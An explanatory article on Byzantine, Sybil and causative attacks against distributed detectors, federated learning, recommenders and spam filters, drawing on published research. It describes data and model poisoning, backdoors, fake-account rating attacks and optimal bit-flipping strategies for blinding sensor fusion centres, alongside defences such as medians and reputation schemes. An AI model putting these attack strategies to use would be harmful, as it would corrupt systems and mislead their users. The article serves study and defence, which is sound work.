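# Byzantine, Sybil and causative attacks on distributed decision making and collaborative filtering

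## What are Byzantine, Sybil and causative attacks, and how do they differ?

Byzantine, Sybil and causative attacks are ways of misleading a system that decides or learns from the reports of many people or machines. For example, a network of radio sensors pools its readings to decide whether a transmitter is on the air. In federated learning, phones or hospitals train a shared model by sending updates to a central server. A film site uses collaborative filtering to predict what one user will like from other users' ratings. A spam filter learns from the mail that reaches its users.

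These systems all have *participants* (the sensors, workers, raters or accounts that send reports) and an *aggregation rule*, which combines the reports into one decision, estimate or model update. An *honest* participant follows the rules and reports what it observed, computed or thinks, even if it is mistaken. An attacker can change the outcome without breaking into the central computer by sending bad reports, which the system often cannot check independently.

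Suppose nine honest people rate a film from 1 to 5, giving it 4, 4, 5, 4, 3, 4, 5, 4 and 3. The site could publish the mean, which is 4.0, or the median (the middle value when the ratings are sorted), which is also 4. The choice hardly matters until someone attacks the ratings, and then how well each rule holds up depends on the kind of attack.

Three research communities came to this problem separately. "Byzantine" comes from work on fault-tolerant computers in the early 1980s, "Sybil" from work on peer-to-peer networks in 2002, and "causative" from a 2006 paper on the security of spam filters and intrusion detectors. "Byzantine" describes what a bad participant may do, "Sybil" how the attacker gained so much influence, and "causative" the channel through which the attack acts. One attack can therefore fit all three terms.

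### Training and operation

A learning system fits a model to data during training, then applies that model to new inputs during operation. A spammer who misspells "Viagra" to get past a trained filter leaves the filter unchanged. But a spammer can also change the filter itself by sending misleading messages for weeks, so that its next version learns wrong associations. The damage then extends to mail from other senders.

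Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, called the first kind of attack *exploratory* and the second *causative*. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) formalized the difference as two games. In both, the defender first chooses a learning algorithm $H$. In the exploratory game, the training data $X$ come from a distribution $P_T$ that the attacker cannot influence, and training produces a classifier $f = H(X)$. The attacker, knowing as much about $X$ and $f$ as the setting allows, then chooses the distribution $P_E$ of the inputs that $f$ will face. The errors $f$ makes on those inputs count against the defender. In the causative game, the attacker also chooses a procedure that determines $P_T$, and so influences $f$ as well as the inputs. A causative attacker can therefore do everything an exploratory attacker can,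 and can also plant a weakness during training and exploit it afterwards.

Later taxonomies kept this division but changed the terms. *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) classifies attacks by whether they target training or inference, another word for operation. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) separates training-time from deployment-time attacks and calls the training-time ones poisoning. In *data poisoning*, the attacker inserts or modifies training examples; in *model poisoning*, the attacker controls the model and its parameters. A *backdoor* is behaviour that the attacker plants in training and that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger, so the attacker must influence both stages.

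The distinction is also less clear when a system retrains on the data it receives. A mail filter, for example, may train next week on the mail it receives this week. Barreno and colleagues warned that such online learning may make causative attacks simpler, and that gradual attacks may be hard to detect.

Some systems, such as a site that publishes a mean or a sensor network that votes under a fixed rule, have no model to train. False reports to these systems are attacks on operation, but "exploratory" is a poor description of them. An exploratory attacker looks for errors in a trained model, whereas a sensor that sends false reports supplies part of the evidence the rule uses.

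### Byzantine: what a bad participant may do

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) compares the failing parts of a computer system to treacherous generals who "may do anything they wish". A Byzantine participant may report anything, whether because of malice or a hardware fault, and may collude with other Byzantine participants. This assumption is deliberately pessimistic, so that proving a rule safe does not require guessing which false reports an attacker will pick.

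If the two raters who gave the film a 5 are Byzantine and report 1 instead, the mean falls from 4.0 to 3.11. The median stays at 4 because the two changed reports only move the middle position from one 4 to another.

On a five-point scale, one rater among nine can move the mean by at most 4/9 of a star. But many systems let a participant send any number, as a worker in shared training often can, and then a single Byzantine report can move the mean to any value. The median is much harder to move. Four dishonest raters among the nine cannot push it below the lowest honest rating, but five can set it to 1. A rule's *breakdown point* is the fraction of corrupted reports at which it can no longer bound its error. This is effectively zero for the mean and one half for the median. Barreno and colleagues cite 2004 work in which David Wagner criticized the common use of averaging in sensor networks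 for this weakness and identified robust replacements.

No decision rule works if every participant lies, so research in this tradition limits the number or share of Byzantine participants. In the generals' case, with unsigned messages, more than two-thirds must be loyal. Such a limit is only useful if the system can count distinct participants. Lamport and colleagues assume that whoever receives a message knows who sent it, which keeps a traitor from inventing extra generals. That assumption is reasonable for components wired together in one machine, but doubtful for a website with open registration, where one person may be able to create many accounts.

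### Sybil: how the attacker gained its weight

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) named the forging of multiple identities after a book about a woman with dissociative identity disorder. It distinguishes an *entity*, the actual person or machine, from an *identity*, which is all that the rest of the system sees. A single attacker controls several Sybil identities, which the system counts as separate participants. People call them sockpuppets on discussion sites. Recommender researchers use the terms *profile injection* and *shilling* when fake accounts carry ratings intended to promote or demote an item.

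If all nine honest ratings stay unchanged and an attacker opens nine accounts that each give the film a 1, the mean of the eighteen ratings is 2.5. The median is 2, halfway between the ninth value (a 1) and the tenth (a 3). With eight fake accounts the median would be 3, and with ten it would be 1.

The median failed when half the reports were dishonest, which is its breakdown point. Only one person in ten was dishonest, a share that a median should withstand, but that person controlled nine of the eighteen accounts. The median's guarantee covers reports rather than people, because its calculation uses no information about who submitted each report.

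None of the nine reports is unusual on its own, since any rater may give a 1. The ratings can even be truthful, because someone who detests the film and gives it a 1 from nine accounts has still carried out a Sybil attack.

The money, effort or computing power needed to create each identity limits a Sybil attacker. Douceur argued that without a central authority to vouch for identities, this limit cannot fully prevent Sybil attacks, except under unrealistic assumptions. On open websites, creating an identity can take little of any of these. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) cites Facebook's report that it removed around 6 billion fake accounts in 2019 alone. That figure doesn't show how many fake accounts survived or did any harm, but it suggests that a cap on the share of bad accounts needs some defence of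 its own.

### Causative: through what channel the attack acts

Suppose the site also trains a recommender on the ratings, so that false ratings affect more than the number displayed on a page. For simplicity, the model learns one score per film, the mean of its ratings, and recommends the film to new users if the score is at least 3.5. The honest ratings give a score of 4.0, so the model recommends the film. Two liars lower the score to 3.11 and nine fake accounts lower it to 2.5, and either is enough to stop the recommendation. If the model learns the median instead, only the nine fake accounts stop it.

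A causative attack influences what a system learns by controlling some of its training data. The reports are now training data, so a Byzantine or Sybil attack on them is causative. The harm comes later and affects people who never saw the ratings.

A causative attacker often has less freedom than a Byzantine participant. Barreno and colleagues note that the attacker may be unable to choose the labels when people carefully label the training data by hand. For example, a spammer can write any message but cannot make a careful reader file it as legitimate mail. The spammer also doesn't control everything in the e-mail, because mail relays add information along the way.

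*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) describes two ways to model the attacker's limits. In an *insertion* model the attacker completely controls a small number of data points, while in an *alteration* model the attacker can change any or all of the data, but only slightly. The paper's example of alteration is an attacker who adds traffic to a network while a detector is learning normal traffic volumes.

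The difference affects which defences help. The two liars and the nine accounts both fit the insertion model, and the median is a good choice when there are few enough insertions. But if an attacker tampers with the rating form so that every rating comes out half a star too low, the mean and the median both fall to 3.5, because the median resists a few extreme values but not a small shift in all of them.

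### Where the three overlap

The nine fake accounts that mislead the recommender are Sybil identities, they behave as Byzantine participants, and their attack is causative. In other cases, the three terms don't all apply. A faulty sensor that sends garbage to a voting network is only Byzantine. The person who hates a film and rates it sincerely from nine accounts, on a site that only publishes an average, is only a Sybil attacker. A spammer who uses one address to mis-train a filter, but can't control the training labels, is a causative attacker with much less power than an attacker has in the Byzantine model.

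Researchers in these traditions also borrow from each other. Douceur took the terms "correct" and "faulty" from the Byzantine literature, and defined faulty entities as able to behave arbitrarily within explicit resource limits. Huang and colleagues used "Byzantine behaviors" to mean crafting inputs that make a learner err.

The best evidence that the overlap is more than shared vocabulary is a theorem by Farhadkhani and colleagues. In federated learning, a server sends out the current model, and each worker uses its own data to compute and return a gradient, a list of numbers giving the direction and size of a change to the model. A Byzantine worker may return any gradient it likes. Critics have called that unrealistic when trusted parties own the machines, and find it more plausible that an attacker would feed false data to a worker that then computes correctly. This second attacker looks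 much weaker. A Byzantine worker can achieve anything the second attacker can by computing a gradient from the same false data and sending it. The survey *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) calls this point trivial.

Farhadkhani and colleagues prove the surprising converse for personalised systems, in which each user $n$ has a local model $\theta_n$ and a penalty ties all the local models to a global model $\rho$. They show that, for any target model, a user has a converging gradient attack that drives $\rho$ to the target if and only if, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, the same user could submit a dataset that brings $\rho$ within $\varepsilon$ of it.

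The attacker first finds a local model that would pull $\rho$ to the target if it were held fixed. The attacker then generates random queries, answers them as that model would, and submits enough answers for the system to learn roughly that model. This works because any user who supplies enough consistent data eventually gets their own preferred model back, a property Farhadkhani and colleagues call local PAC* learning. The property is there to benefit honest users and is hard to object to, but it also makes the attack possible.

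The theorem applies only when each user's loss function is convex (bowl-shaped, with no dips above the lowest point), the learning rate is constant, and the gradient attack settles to a limit. The proof does not cover deep neural networks, because training them is not a convex problem. When the conditions do hold, a server that could verify every worker's computation would still be open to a data poisoning attack that is just as harmful in the end, and fake accounts are an easy way to deliver the poisoned data.

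Because these attacks overlap, each defense relies on a condition that another attack can remove. The median works only if the share of bad reports stays below a limit, and an attacker can exceed that limit by creating Sybil identities. Identity checks restore the limit but don't stop a verified user from lying. Cleaning the training data doesn't stop exploratory attacks.

### The three-axis taxonomy

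*Causative* was originally one value on one axis of a larger scheme that Barreno and colleagues set out in 2006 and extended in 2010. The scheme is about classifiers that separate harmful inputs from benign ones, so a *false negative* is a harmful input that the classifier lets through and a *false positive* is a benign input that it blocks.

The first axis is *influence*, which is either causative or exploratory. The second is the *security violation*. An integrity attack gets harmful inputs through as false negatives, while an availability attack denies people the use of the system. The 2006 version defined an availability attack as causing so many false positives and false negatives that the system became useless; the 2010 version describes it as denial of service, usually through false positives. The third axis is *specificity*, which ranges continuously from targeted attacks on one particular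 input to indiscriminate attacks on a broad class. Huang and colleagues later added privacy as a third kind of security violation, in which the attacker tries to extract confidential information from the learner.

In the game between attacker and defender, the influence axis determines who can move and when. The other two axes affect the losses. An integrity attack causes the defender losses through false negatives, and a targeted attack concentrates the losses on a few inputs.

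The three axes have two values each, which gives eight classes of attack. Barreno and colleagues illustrated them with four stories about a spam filter, each with two variants.

| Class and story | Targeted | Indiscriminate |
|---|---|---|
| Causative integrity: the spam foretold | Mis-train the filter to pass one particular spam | Mis-train it to pass any one of several spams |
| Causative availability: the rogue filter | Mis-train the filter to block a certain legitimate message | Mis-train it to block normal mail broadly |
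| Exploratory integrity: the shifty spammer | Disguise a chosen spam | Look for any spam that gets through |
| Exploratory availability: the mistaken identity | Flood one particular inbox with replies | Flood any of several inboxes |

In the "spam foretold" attack, the attacker first sends harmless messages that contain the same words as a future spam campaign. For example, the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" becomes "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that only checks which words are present treats the two as identical, so if it trains on the harmless version first, the spam is more likely to get through later. The attacker has to get the timing right, and it may be difficult to make a word as strongly associated with spam as "Viagra" seem harmless this way.

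The rogue filter attack works in the other direction. The attacker sends spam padded with ordinary words, and the filter learns to treat those words as signs of spam. Barreno and colleagues tried this on SpamBayes, a widely known statistical filter. A spammer might use the attack to frustrate users into switching the filter off, and an unscrupulous business might use it to block a competitor's e-mail orders.

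In the familiar shifty spammer attack, the spammer replaces telltale words with rarer synonyms. In the mistaken identity attack, the attacker sends spam with the victim's address as the sender, and the victim is flooded with bounce messages, holiday replies and angry complaints. This second attack hardly involves the learner. The two exploratory availability classes, out of eight in total, are included mostly for completeness. Barreno and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks on learning components are uncommon, and they suspect that an attacker who cannot influence training has easier ways to cause a denial of service.

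The attack on the film loosely fits the scheme. It is causative when the ratings are used to train a recommender, and targeted because it concerns one film. Keeping a good film away from viewers resembles an availability attack, and promoting a bad one resembles an integrity attack, but these are only analogies because a rating site has no agreed class of harmful films.

### What the axes leave out

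The taxonomy does not account for the number of identities an attacker holds. Barreno and colleagues measure a causative attacker's strength by the fraction of the training data the attacker controls and how freely the attacker can shape it. Suppose an attacker wrote 500 of 10,000 training messages. Whether all 500 came from one address or one each came from 500 addresses, the attack belongs to the same class and the attacker controls 5% of the data. But a rule that admits at most ten messages per sender would cut the first attack to ten messages and leave the second intact.

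The axes also don't distinguish distributed learners from centralized ones. In the causative game, the defender holds the training data and could, at least in principle, inspect it for anything odd. In federated training, the data stay with the workers and the server receives only their updates, so a worker can send a made-up update without using any data. NIST classifies this as model poisoning, which it describes as most prevalent in federated learning and in supply-chain attacks. NIST lists six attacker capabilities for predictive systems: control of training data, of the model, of test data and of source code, limits on control of the labels, and access to query the model. The list doesn't include the number of identities an attacker controls, so the number of Sybil accounts has to be specified separately.

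| Attack | What the attacker controls | Usual limit on the attacker | Settings in which researchers study it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byzantine | Everything that some participants report, in collusion if it helps | A maximum number or share of Byzantine participants | Fault-tolerant computing, sensor networks, shared model training |
| Sybil | How many identities the system counts as separate participants | The cost of an identity, or the need for someone trusted to vouch for it | Peer-to-peer networks, online voting and reviews, recommender systems |
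| Causative | Some of the data from which the system learns | A share of the training data or a maximum degree of alteration, often with no control over labels | Spam filters, intrusion and malware detectors, recommender systems and other trained models |

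## How many lying sensors make a distributed detector useless?

How many lying participants a system can withstand depends on what the honest ones are trying to do. Generals who have to agree on a plan can do so only if more than two-thirds of them are loyal. Sensors that each send one bit to a trusted centre stay useful until half of them lie, at least if the liars know no more than the honest sensors do. Other assumptions about the reports and the attackers can move that limit to almost anywhere between 0% and 100% of the sensors.

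### Agreement among generals

In the Byzantine generals problem, a commander sends an order, "attack" or "retreat", to several lieutenants camped around a city. The generals communicate only by messenger, and some of them may be traitors. Lamport and colleagues looked for a procedure that ensures that all loyal lieutenants follow the same order and that, if the commander is loyal, they follow the order the commander gave.

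With three generals and one traitor, no such procedure exists if the messages are unsigned. Course notes from Imperial College London explain why. Suppose the commander tells Lieutenant 1 to attack, and Lieutenant 2 then tells Lieutenant 1 that the commander said "retreat". If Lieutenant 2 is lying, the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 1 must attack. But Lieutenant 1 would receive the same messages if the commander were the traitor and had sent the two lieutenants different orders, so Lieutenant 1 attacks in that case too. In that case, Lieutenant 2 has an order to retreat and a report of an order to attack, and by the same reasoning retreats. The two loyal lieutenants then do different things.

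In larger armies too, coping with $m$ traitors takes at least $3m+1$ generals. If $3m$ generals could do it, three generals could each simulate $m$ of them and so solve the three-general case, which has no solution.

Four generals, a commander and three lieutenants, can agree on an order even if one of them is a traitor. Each lieutenant passes the commander's order on to the other two, then follows the majority of the three versions. If one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant still has two true versions out of three. If the commander lies, all the lieutenants are loyal, so they hold the same three versions and reach the same majority. Shostak found an algorithm for four processors, and Pease generalized it. Lamport and colleagues described the general method more simply in a 1982 paper.

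Signatures that nobody can forge remove the one-third limit, so the problem has a solution for any number of generals and traitors. A lying lieutenant can no longer invent an order from the commander. If the commander signs two different orders, the lieutenants can compare them, discover the conflict and fall back on an agreed default such as retreating.

### Why detection has a different threshold

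The review *Distributed Inference with Byzantine Data* (2013) applies the Byzantine generals' problem to networks in which remote sensors send data to a *fusion centre*, the central node that combines the data into one decision. The attacker is an insider who knows the centre's algorithm and may falsify the data.

The trusted centre removes the problem that defeated the three generals. Each sensor reports only to the centre, so a liar can't tell different participants different things, and the sensors don't need to agree among themselves. But the centre has to allow for mistakes, because an honest sensor, unlike a loyal general passing on an order, may miss a signal or report one that isn't there. Signatures also help less here, because they prove which sensor sent a report but not whether it is true.

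The two thresholds also mean different things. With fewer than one-third traitors, the generals can be sure of agreeing. At the detector's threshold, the reports carry no information, so the centre can do no better than its prior belief. Researchers call this *blinding* the centre. Below this threshold, the centre may still be wrong much of the time.

### A detector with one-bit sensors

Sharing radio spectrum is the standard practical case. A licensed user has first claim on a channel, and unlicensed radios may transmit on it when it is idle. A single radio cannot reliably tell whether the channel is idle, because noise, obstacles and fading can hide the licensed signal. *Byzantine Attack and Defense in Cognitive Radio Networks* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2015) surveys attacks on networks in which the unlicensed radios pool their readings to detect that signal more reliably.

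*Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* (Kailkhura, Han and colleagues, 2013) analyses a simple version of such a network. The signal is either absent (hypothesis $H_0$) or present (hypothesis $H_1$). Each of $N$ sensors takes a reading, compares it with a threshold and decides on 0 for "no signal" or 1 for "signal". Sending one bit instead of the full reading saves bandwidth and energy. The detection probability $P_d$ is the chance that a sensor decides on 1 when the signal is present, and the false-alarm probability $P_f$ is the chance that it does so when the signal is absent.

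An honest sensor sends its one-bit decision unchanged. A fraction $\alpha$ of the sensors are Byzantine. They sense as accurately as the honest ones but may flip the bit before sending it. The attacker chooses the probability $P_{10}$ that a Byzantine sensor turns a 0 into a 1 and the probability $P_{01}$ that it turns a 1 into a 0.

The centre uses a *K-out-of-N rule*, which declares a signal if at least $K$ of the $N$ reports are 1. With $K=1$ a single 1 is enough, and with $K$ just over $N/2$ the rule is a majority vote. The centre uses the known frequency of the signal to choose the $K$ that minimises its error rate.

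Several assumptions make the calculation tractable. The sensors' errors are independent given the true state of the channel. Messages arrive without errors, and the Byzantine sensors can't alter what honest sensors send. Each attacker acts alone, using only its own reading. The centre knows $\alpha$ but not which sensors are Byzantine, so it treats every sensor as Byzantine with probability $\alpha$. Kailkhura and colleagues suggest that a centre could learn $\alpha$ from the reports over time, but leave that problem aside.

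### The blinding condition

A report of 1 can come from an honest sensor that decided on 1, a Byzantine sensor that decided on 1 and left it alone, or a Byzantine sensor that flipped a 0. When the signal is present, the chance that a report is 1 is therefore

$$\pi_{1,1} = \alpha\left[P_{10}(1-P_d) + (1-P_{01})P_d\right] + (1-\alpha)P_d .$$

When the signal is absent, the chance $\pi_{1,0}$ has the same form with $P_f$ in place of $P_d$. Subtracting one from the other gives

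$$\pi_{1,1}-\pi_{1,0} = (P_d-P_f)\left[1-\alpha(P_{10}+P_{01})\right].$$

The centre learns from the reports only because 1s are more common when there is a signal. If the difference is zero, the reports look the same either way and the centre is blind. For sensors that are any good, so that $P_d$ is greater than $P_f$, this happens when

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{P_{10}+P_{01}} .$$

Neither probability can exceed 1, so attackers must control at least half the sensors to blind the centre. With exactly half, they can do so by reversing every bit.

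If sensors have $P_d = 0.9$ and $P_f = 0.1$ and none are Byzantine, a report is 1 with probability 0.9 when there is a signal and 0.1 when there isn't. If a fifth of the sensors are Byzantine and reverse their reports, the first probability falls to $0.2\times0.1 + 0.8\times0.9 = 0.74$ and the second rises to $0.2\times0.9 + 0.8\times0.1 = 0.26$. If half are Byzantine ($\alpha = 0.5$), both probabilities are 0.5.

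On a channel that is busy half the time, eleven such sensors using a majority vote would be wrong about 0.03% of the time without an attack. The error rate rises to 4% at $\alpha=0.2$, 29% at $\alpha=0.4$ and 50% at $\alpha=0.5$, where the network is blind, or no better than guessing. A small network can therefore become nearly useless well before $\alpha$ reaches 0.5.

Below the blinding fraction, adding sensors can offset the effect of the lying ones. At $\alpha=0.4$, going from 11 sensors to 101 lowers the error rate from 29% to about 5%. At $\alpha=0.5$, no number of sensors helps because their reports are uninformative. The improvement at lower fractions depends on the sensors making independent errors. If one building blocks the signal to a whole group of radios, adding more radios to that group helps much less.

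When more than half the sensors are attackers, they should not reverse every bit. At $\alpha=0.8$ the chance of a 1 would be 0.26 with a signal and 0.74 without, and a centre that knew this could invert the reports. The attackers do better to reverse bits less often, so that $P_{10}+P_{01}=1/0.8=1.25$. For example, each of them could reverse its bit with probability 0.625. Half of all the bits then arrive reversed, and the centre again can't learn from them whether there is a signal.

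### When the attackers know more than the sensors

A Byzantine sensor that reverses its own decision will sometimes send a correct report by accident. When the signal is present and the sensor misses it, flipping the 0 gives the centre a correct 1. An attacker who knew the real state of the channel would not make this mistake.

Marano, Matta and Tong analysed this better-informed attacker in 2009. Nadendla, Han and Varshney (2013), in *Distributed Inference with M-ary Quantized Data in the Presence of Byzantine Attacks*, call it an extreme case, and Kailkhura and colleagues regard the assumption as unrealistic but useful as a bound. With one-bit reports, the attackers always send 0 when the signal is present and 1 when it is absent. The chance of a 1 is then $(1-\alpha)P_d$ with a signal and $\alpha+(1-\alpha)P_f$ without. Setting these equal gives

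$$\alpha = \frac{P_d-P_f}{1+P_d-P_f} .$$

For sensors with $P_d=0.9$ and $P_f=0.1$, attackers who know the truth must control a fraction $0.8/1.8$, or about 0.44, of the sensors. Knowing the truth helps them little here because their own readings are already right 90% of the time. It helps far more when the sensors are poor. If $P_d=0.6$ and $P_f=0.4$, the informed attackers need only one sensor in six, while attackers who rely on their own readings still need half.

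Real attackers may fall somewhere in between. Zhang and colleagues give a general formula in which the blinding fraction depends on how well each side can sense:

$$\alpha = \frac{P_d^H-P_f^H}{(P_d^B-P_f^B)+(P_d^H-P_f^H)} ,$$

where $H$ marks the honest sensors and $B$ the Byzantine ones. Equal ability gives one half, and perfect knowledge on the Byzantine side gives the formula for informed attackers. The attackers can improve their knowledge by comparing readings with each other or by eavesdropping on honest reports. The formula looks at one report at a time, however. Attackers who coordinate may send suspiciously similar reports, and a centre that looked at the whole pattern might still learn something from it.

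### Sending more than one bit

Instead of answering yes or no, sensors could report signal strength on a scale with $M$ levels. Nadendla and colleagues studied an attacker who doesn't know the thresholds that separate the levels. They found that the blinding fraction rises to

$$\alpha = \frac{M-1}{M} .$$

This is one half for one-bit reports, 0.75 for two bits (four levels), 0.875 for three bits and more than 0.996 for eight bits.

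This attacker's best strategy is to replace each true level with one of the others at random. Consider the case where there are four levels and three-quarters of the sensors do this. If a sensor's reading is level 3, the centre receives a 3 only if the sensor is honest, which has probability 0.25. If the reading is some other level, the centre receives a 3 only if the sensor is Byzantine and picks level 3 from the three false levels it could send, which has probability $0.75\times\frac{1}{3}=0.25$. So a report of 3 is equally likely whatever the sensor read, and the same is true of every other level.

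The result makes finer reports look like a strong defence, though they use more bandwidth and energy. But it depends on the attacker treating the levels as meaningless labels. An attacker would probably guess that level 1 is weak and level 4 is strong, and could swap 1 with 4 and 2 with 3. In Nadendla and colleagues' spectrum-sensing example, the pattern of readings with a signal is the mirror image of the pattern without one. If half the sensors swap their levels like this, the centre receives an equal mixture of the two patterns whether or not there is a signal, so it cannot tell the two cases apart, however many levels there are.

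An attacker who knows the truth and the statistics of honest readings can also make the two situations look identical by having half the sensors imitate what honest sensors would report in the opposite situation. The 99.6% figure for eight-bit reports applies to an attacker who knows very little, so a designer shouldn't count on it.

### Averaging raw measurements

Some networks use the readings without reducing them to levels. Kailkhura, Brahma and Varshney (2015), in *Consensus based Detection in the Presence of Data Falsification Attacks*, consider a network of radios with no fusion centre. Each radio measures the energy it receives, then repeatedly adjusts this value towards its neighbours' values until the whole network settles on a weighted average. The radios declare that a signal is present if this average exceeds a threshold.

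The attackers in this model know the truth. With probability $P$, a Byzantine radio adds an amount $D$ to its measurement when there is no signal and subtracts $D$ when there is one. Suppose all radios have equal weight and a signal raises an honest measurement by $s$ on average. A signal then changes a Byzantine radio's number by $s-2PD$ on average, which is negative if $D$ is large enough. Across the network, the average changes by $s-2\alpha PD$, and the signal leaves no trace in its expected value when

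$$\alpha = \frac{s}{2PD} .$$

This fraction is one-third when $s=5$, $P=1$ and $D=7.5$, and one-tenth when $D$ is 25 instead. Kailkhura, Brahma and Varshney give an example in which two attackers among six radios are enough to make the detector useless. If the network accepts any number as a report, one attacker is enough, because a single extreme value can move a mean by any amount. A Byzantine radio that chooses its own weight in the average can also gain influence that way.

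"Blind" has a weaker meaning in this model, only that the average has the same expected value with and without a signal. The individual measurements may still be informative. A very large $D$ also produces numbers that no honest radio would send, including negative energies. The weakness comes from averaging numbers of unlimited size. A centre that received every measurement could convert each one to a single bit itself, which would restore the limit for one-bit reports, about 0.44 for the sensors with $P_d=0.9$ and $P_f=0.1$.

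The fractions for one-bit reports assume that every sensor reports directly to the centre. In a tree-shaped network, sensors pass reports up through other sensors. *Distributed Detection in Tree Topologies with Byzantines* (2013) points out that malicious nodes can then alter the decisions of a large part of the network. One captured node near the top may do as much damage as many at the edge, so counting Byzantine sensors understates the danger.

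### The best attack when the attackers are too few to blind the centre

Attackers who control fewer than half the sensors and rely on their own readings can't erase all the information when each sensor reports one bit. Their best strategy then depends on what they know about the centre's rule and what information the centre has about them.

If the centre knows the attackers' flipping probabilities and chooses the best $K$ in response, the attackers should reverse every bit. Kailkhura and colleagues proved this for networks of any size. *Asymptotic Analysis of Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* (Kailkhura, Han and colleagues, 2014) reaches the same answer for very large networks, using how quickly the error rate shrinks as sensors are added as its measure of performance.

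Many centres use a fixed majority vote rather than adapting. The best attack against them is to reverse every decision, always report "signal" or always report "no signal", depending on the sensors and on how often the signal is present.

Consider eleven sensors with $P_d=0.8$ and $P_f=0.1$, on a channel that is busy 60% of the time, with $\alpha=0.3$. The model gives these error rates:

| Attack | Error rate with a majority vote ($K=6$) | Error rate with the best $K$ for that attack |
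|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 0.2% ($K=5$) |
| Always report "signal" | 7.5% | 3.4% ($K=7$) |
| Always report "no signal" | 20.5% | 2.2% ($K=3$) |
| Reverse every bit | 17.6% | 16.8% ($K=5$) |

Always reporting "no signal" does the most damage to a centre that keeps using the majority vote. But a centre that knows about this attack can lower $K$ to 3, and the attack then achieves very little. Reversing every bit does slightly less damage against the majority vote, but changing $K$ barely helps the centre. An attacker should therefore reverse every bit if they expect the centre to adapt, but may do better by always reporting "no signal" if they are sure it won't.

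Kailkhura and colleagues prove the result about majority votes only when $\alpha$ is below a limit, about 0.31 for these sensors. Their numerical example uses the same $P_d$ and $P_f$ but sets $\alpha=0.37$, which is above that limit. It shows the same pattern, so the result may hold more widely, though one example doesn't establish that.

An attacker who doesn't know $K$ can still try to make each report wrong as often as possible. Usually this also means flipping every report, but not if one hypothesis is much more likely than the other. Suppose the signal is present 90% of the time, again with $P_d=0.8$ and $P_f=0.1$. A sensor decides on 0 correctly with probability $0.1\times0.9=0.09$ and by mistake with probability $0.9\times0.2=0.18$. Two-thirds of the 0s are therefore errors, and flipping them would correct more reports than it corrupted, so the attacker does best to flip only the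 1s.

The centre also needs a rough estimate of how many attackers there are. If it has only an upper limit on $\alpha$, the 2014 analysis recommends designing the rule for that limit. If there are fewer attackers, the error rate then shrinks with network size at least as quickly as it would at the limit. This guarantee no longer holds if the limit is too low, for instance because one attacker has registered many radios.

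### What attackers want from shared spectrum

All these calculations assume that the attacker wants the centre to be wrong as often as possible. An attacker on a shared radio channel may have a narrower aim, and Zhang and colleagues distinguish two. In *vandalism*, the attackers report an idle channel when it is busy, so that honest radios transmit over the licensed user. In *exploitation*, they report a busy channel when it is idle, so that honest radios stay away and the attackers have the channel to themselves.

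Each aim requires only one kind of lie. An exploiter has no reason to turn 1s into 0s, so $P_{01}=0$ and the blinding condition gives $\alpha=1$, which means exploiters can't blind the centre unless they control every sensor. But they can achieve their aim without blinding it. With the eleven sensors in the table, honest reporting and a majority vote produce a false alarm in about 0.03% of idle periods. If 30% of the sensors always report "signal", the false-alarm rate rises to 18%, and honest radios lose those idle periods.

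The choice of $K$ can make this much worse. A network might set $K=1$ to protect the licensed user, so that it stays off the channel whenever any radio reports a signal. A single exploiter can then keep all the honest radios off the channel permanently. If the network instead sets $K=N$, so that all radios must report a signal, a single vandal can hide every transmission. Both networks fail their users even though the fraction of lying radios is far below the blinding fraction and a better rule could still extract plenty of information from the reports.

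These networks can't easily check which radios are lying, because the licensed transmitter doesn't exchange messages with the unlicensed radios and so never confirms whether it was on the air. An honest radio behind a hill may be wrong as often as a malicious one. Zhang and colleagues note that this uncertainty helps attackers hide.

An attacker can also falsify reports from honest sensors without their owners' knowledge. Nadendla and colleagues describe a man-in-the-middle attack in which the attacker poses as the fusion centre to collect a sensor's true report, then sends a false one to the real centre under that sensor's identity.

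Constant lying makes attackers easier to identify, so those who want to keep their advantage have a reason to lie only some of the time. Zhang and colleagues describe attackers who lie only with a certain probability, only when their lies could change the outcome, or only until they come under too much suspicion. Lying less often does less harm in any one period, and in the one-bit model it also raises the fraction of sensors that attackers need to blind the centre. If they reverse their bits only 60% of the time, that fraction rises from one half to $1/1.2$, or about 83%. A centre that keeps a record of each sensor's reports can therefore limit the damage even before it identifies anyone, because the record gives attackers a reason to lie less often.

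## How can a fusion centre identify or tolerate lying sensors?

A centre that keeps a record of past reports can look for sensors that often disagree with its decisions and ignore those sensors. This works only if its decisions are usually right. Alternatively, it can keep every sensor and weight each one's reports according to its record, but it must then know how often each sensor errs and how often it lies. A third approach treats the attack as a game. The centre then doesn't need to know how often the attackers lie, but it must know roughly how many there are and what choices they have.

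### Counting disagreements

*Countering Byzantine attacks in cognitive radio networks* (Rawat, Anand and colleagues, 2010) proposes a simple way to find and remove attackers in spectrum sensing. In each period, the centre combines all the reports into a provisional decision and records which sensors' reports differed from it. After $T$ periods, it excludes every sensor whose count of differing reports exceeds a threshold, then decides using the remaining reports.

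Suppose honest sensors are wrong 10% of the time, Byzantine sensors reverse every bit, and the centre's provisional decisions are always right. Over 20 periods, an honest sensor disagrees with the centre twice on average and a Byzantine one 18 times. A threshold of ten disagreements separates the two groups almost perfectly.

The gap shrinks when the centre makes mistakes. If its provisional decisions are wrong 30% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to any one sensor's, the averages become 6.8 and 13.2 disagreements. At 50%, both averages are 10. If attackers control the vote and the decisions are usually wrong, honest sensors disagree with them most often and the centre removes those sensors instead. *Collaborative Spectrum Sensing in the Presence of Byzantine Attacks* (2010) shows that above a certain fraction of attackers, no reputation scheme achieves any gain.

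Attackers who lie rarely are also hard to find. A sensor that flips one bit in ten is wrong 18% of the time, compared with 10% for an honest sensor. If the centre excludes sensors with four or more disagreements in 20 periods, it catches about half of these liars but removes 13% of the honest sensors. This failure is less serious than attackers controlling the vote, because rare lies do less harm.

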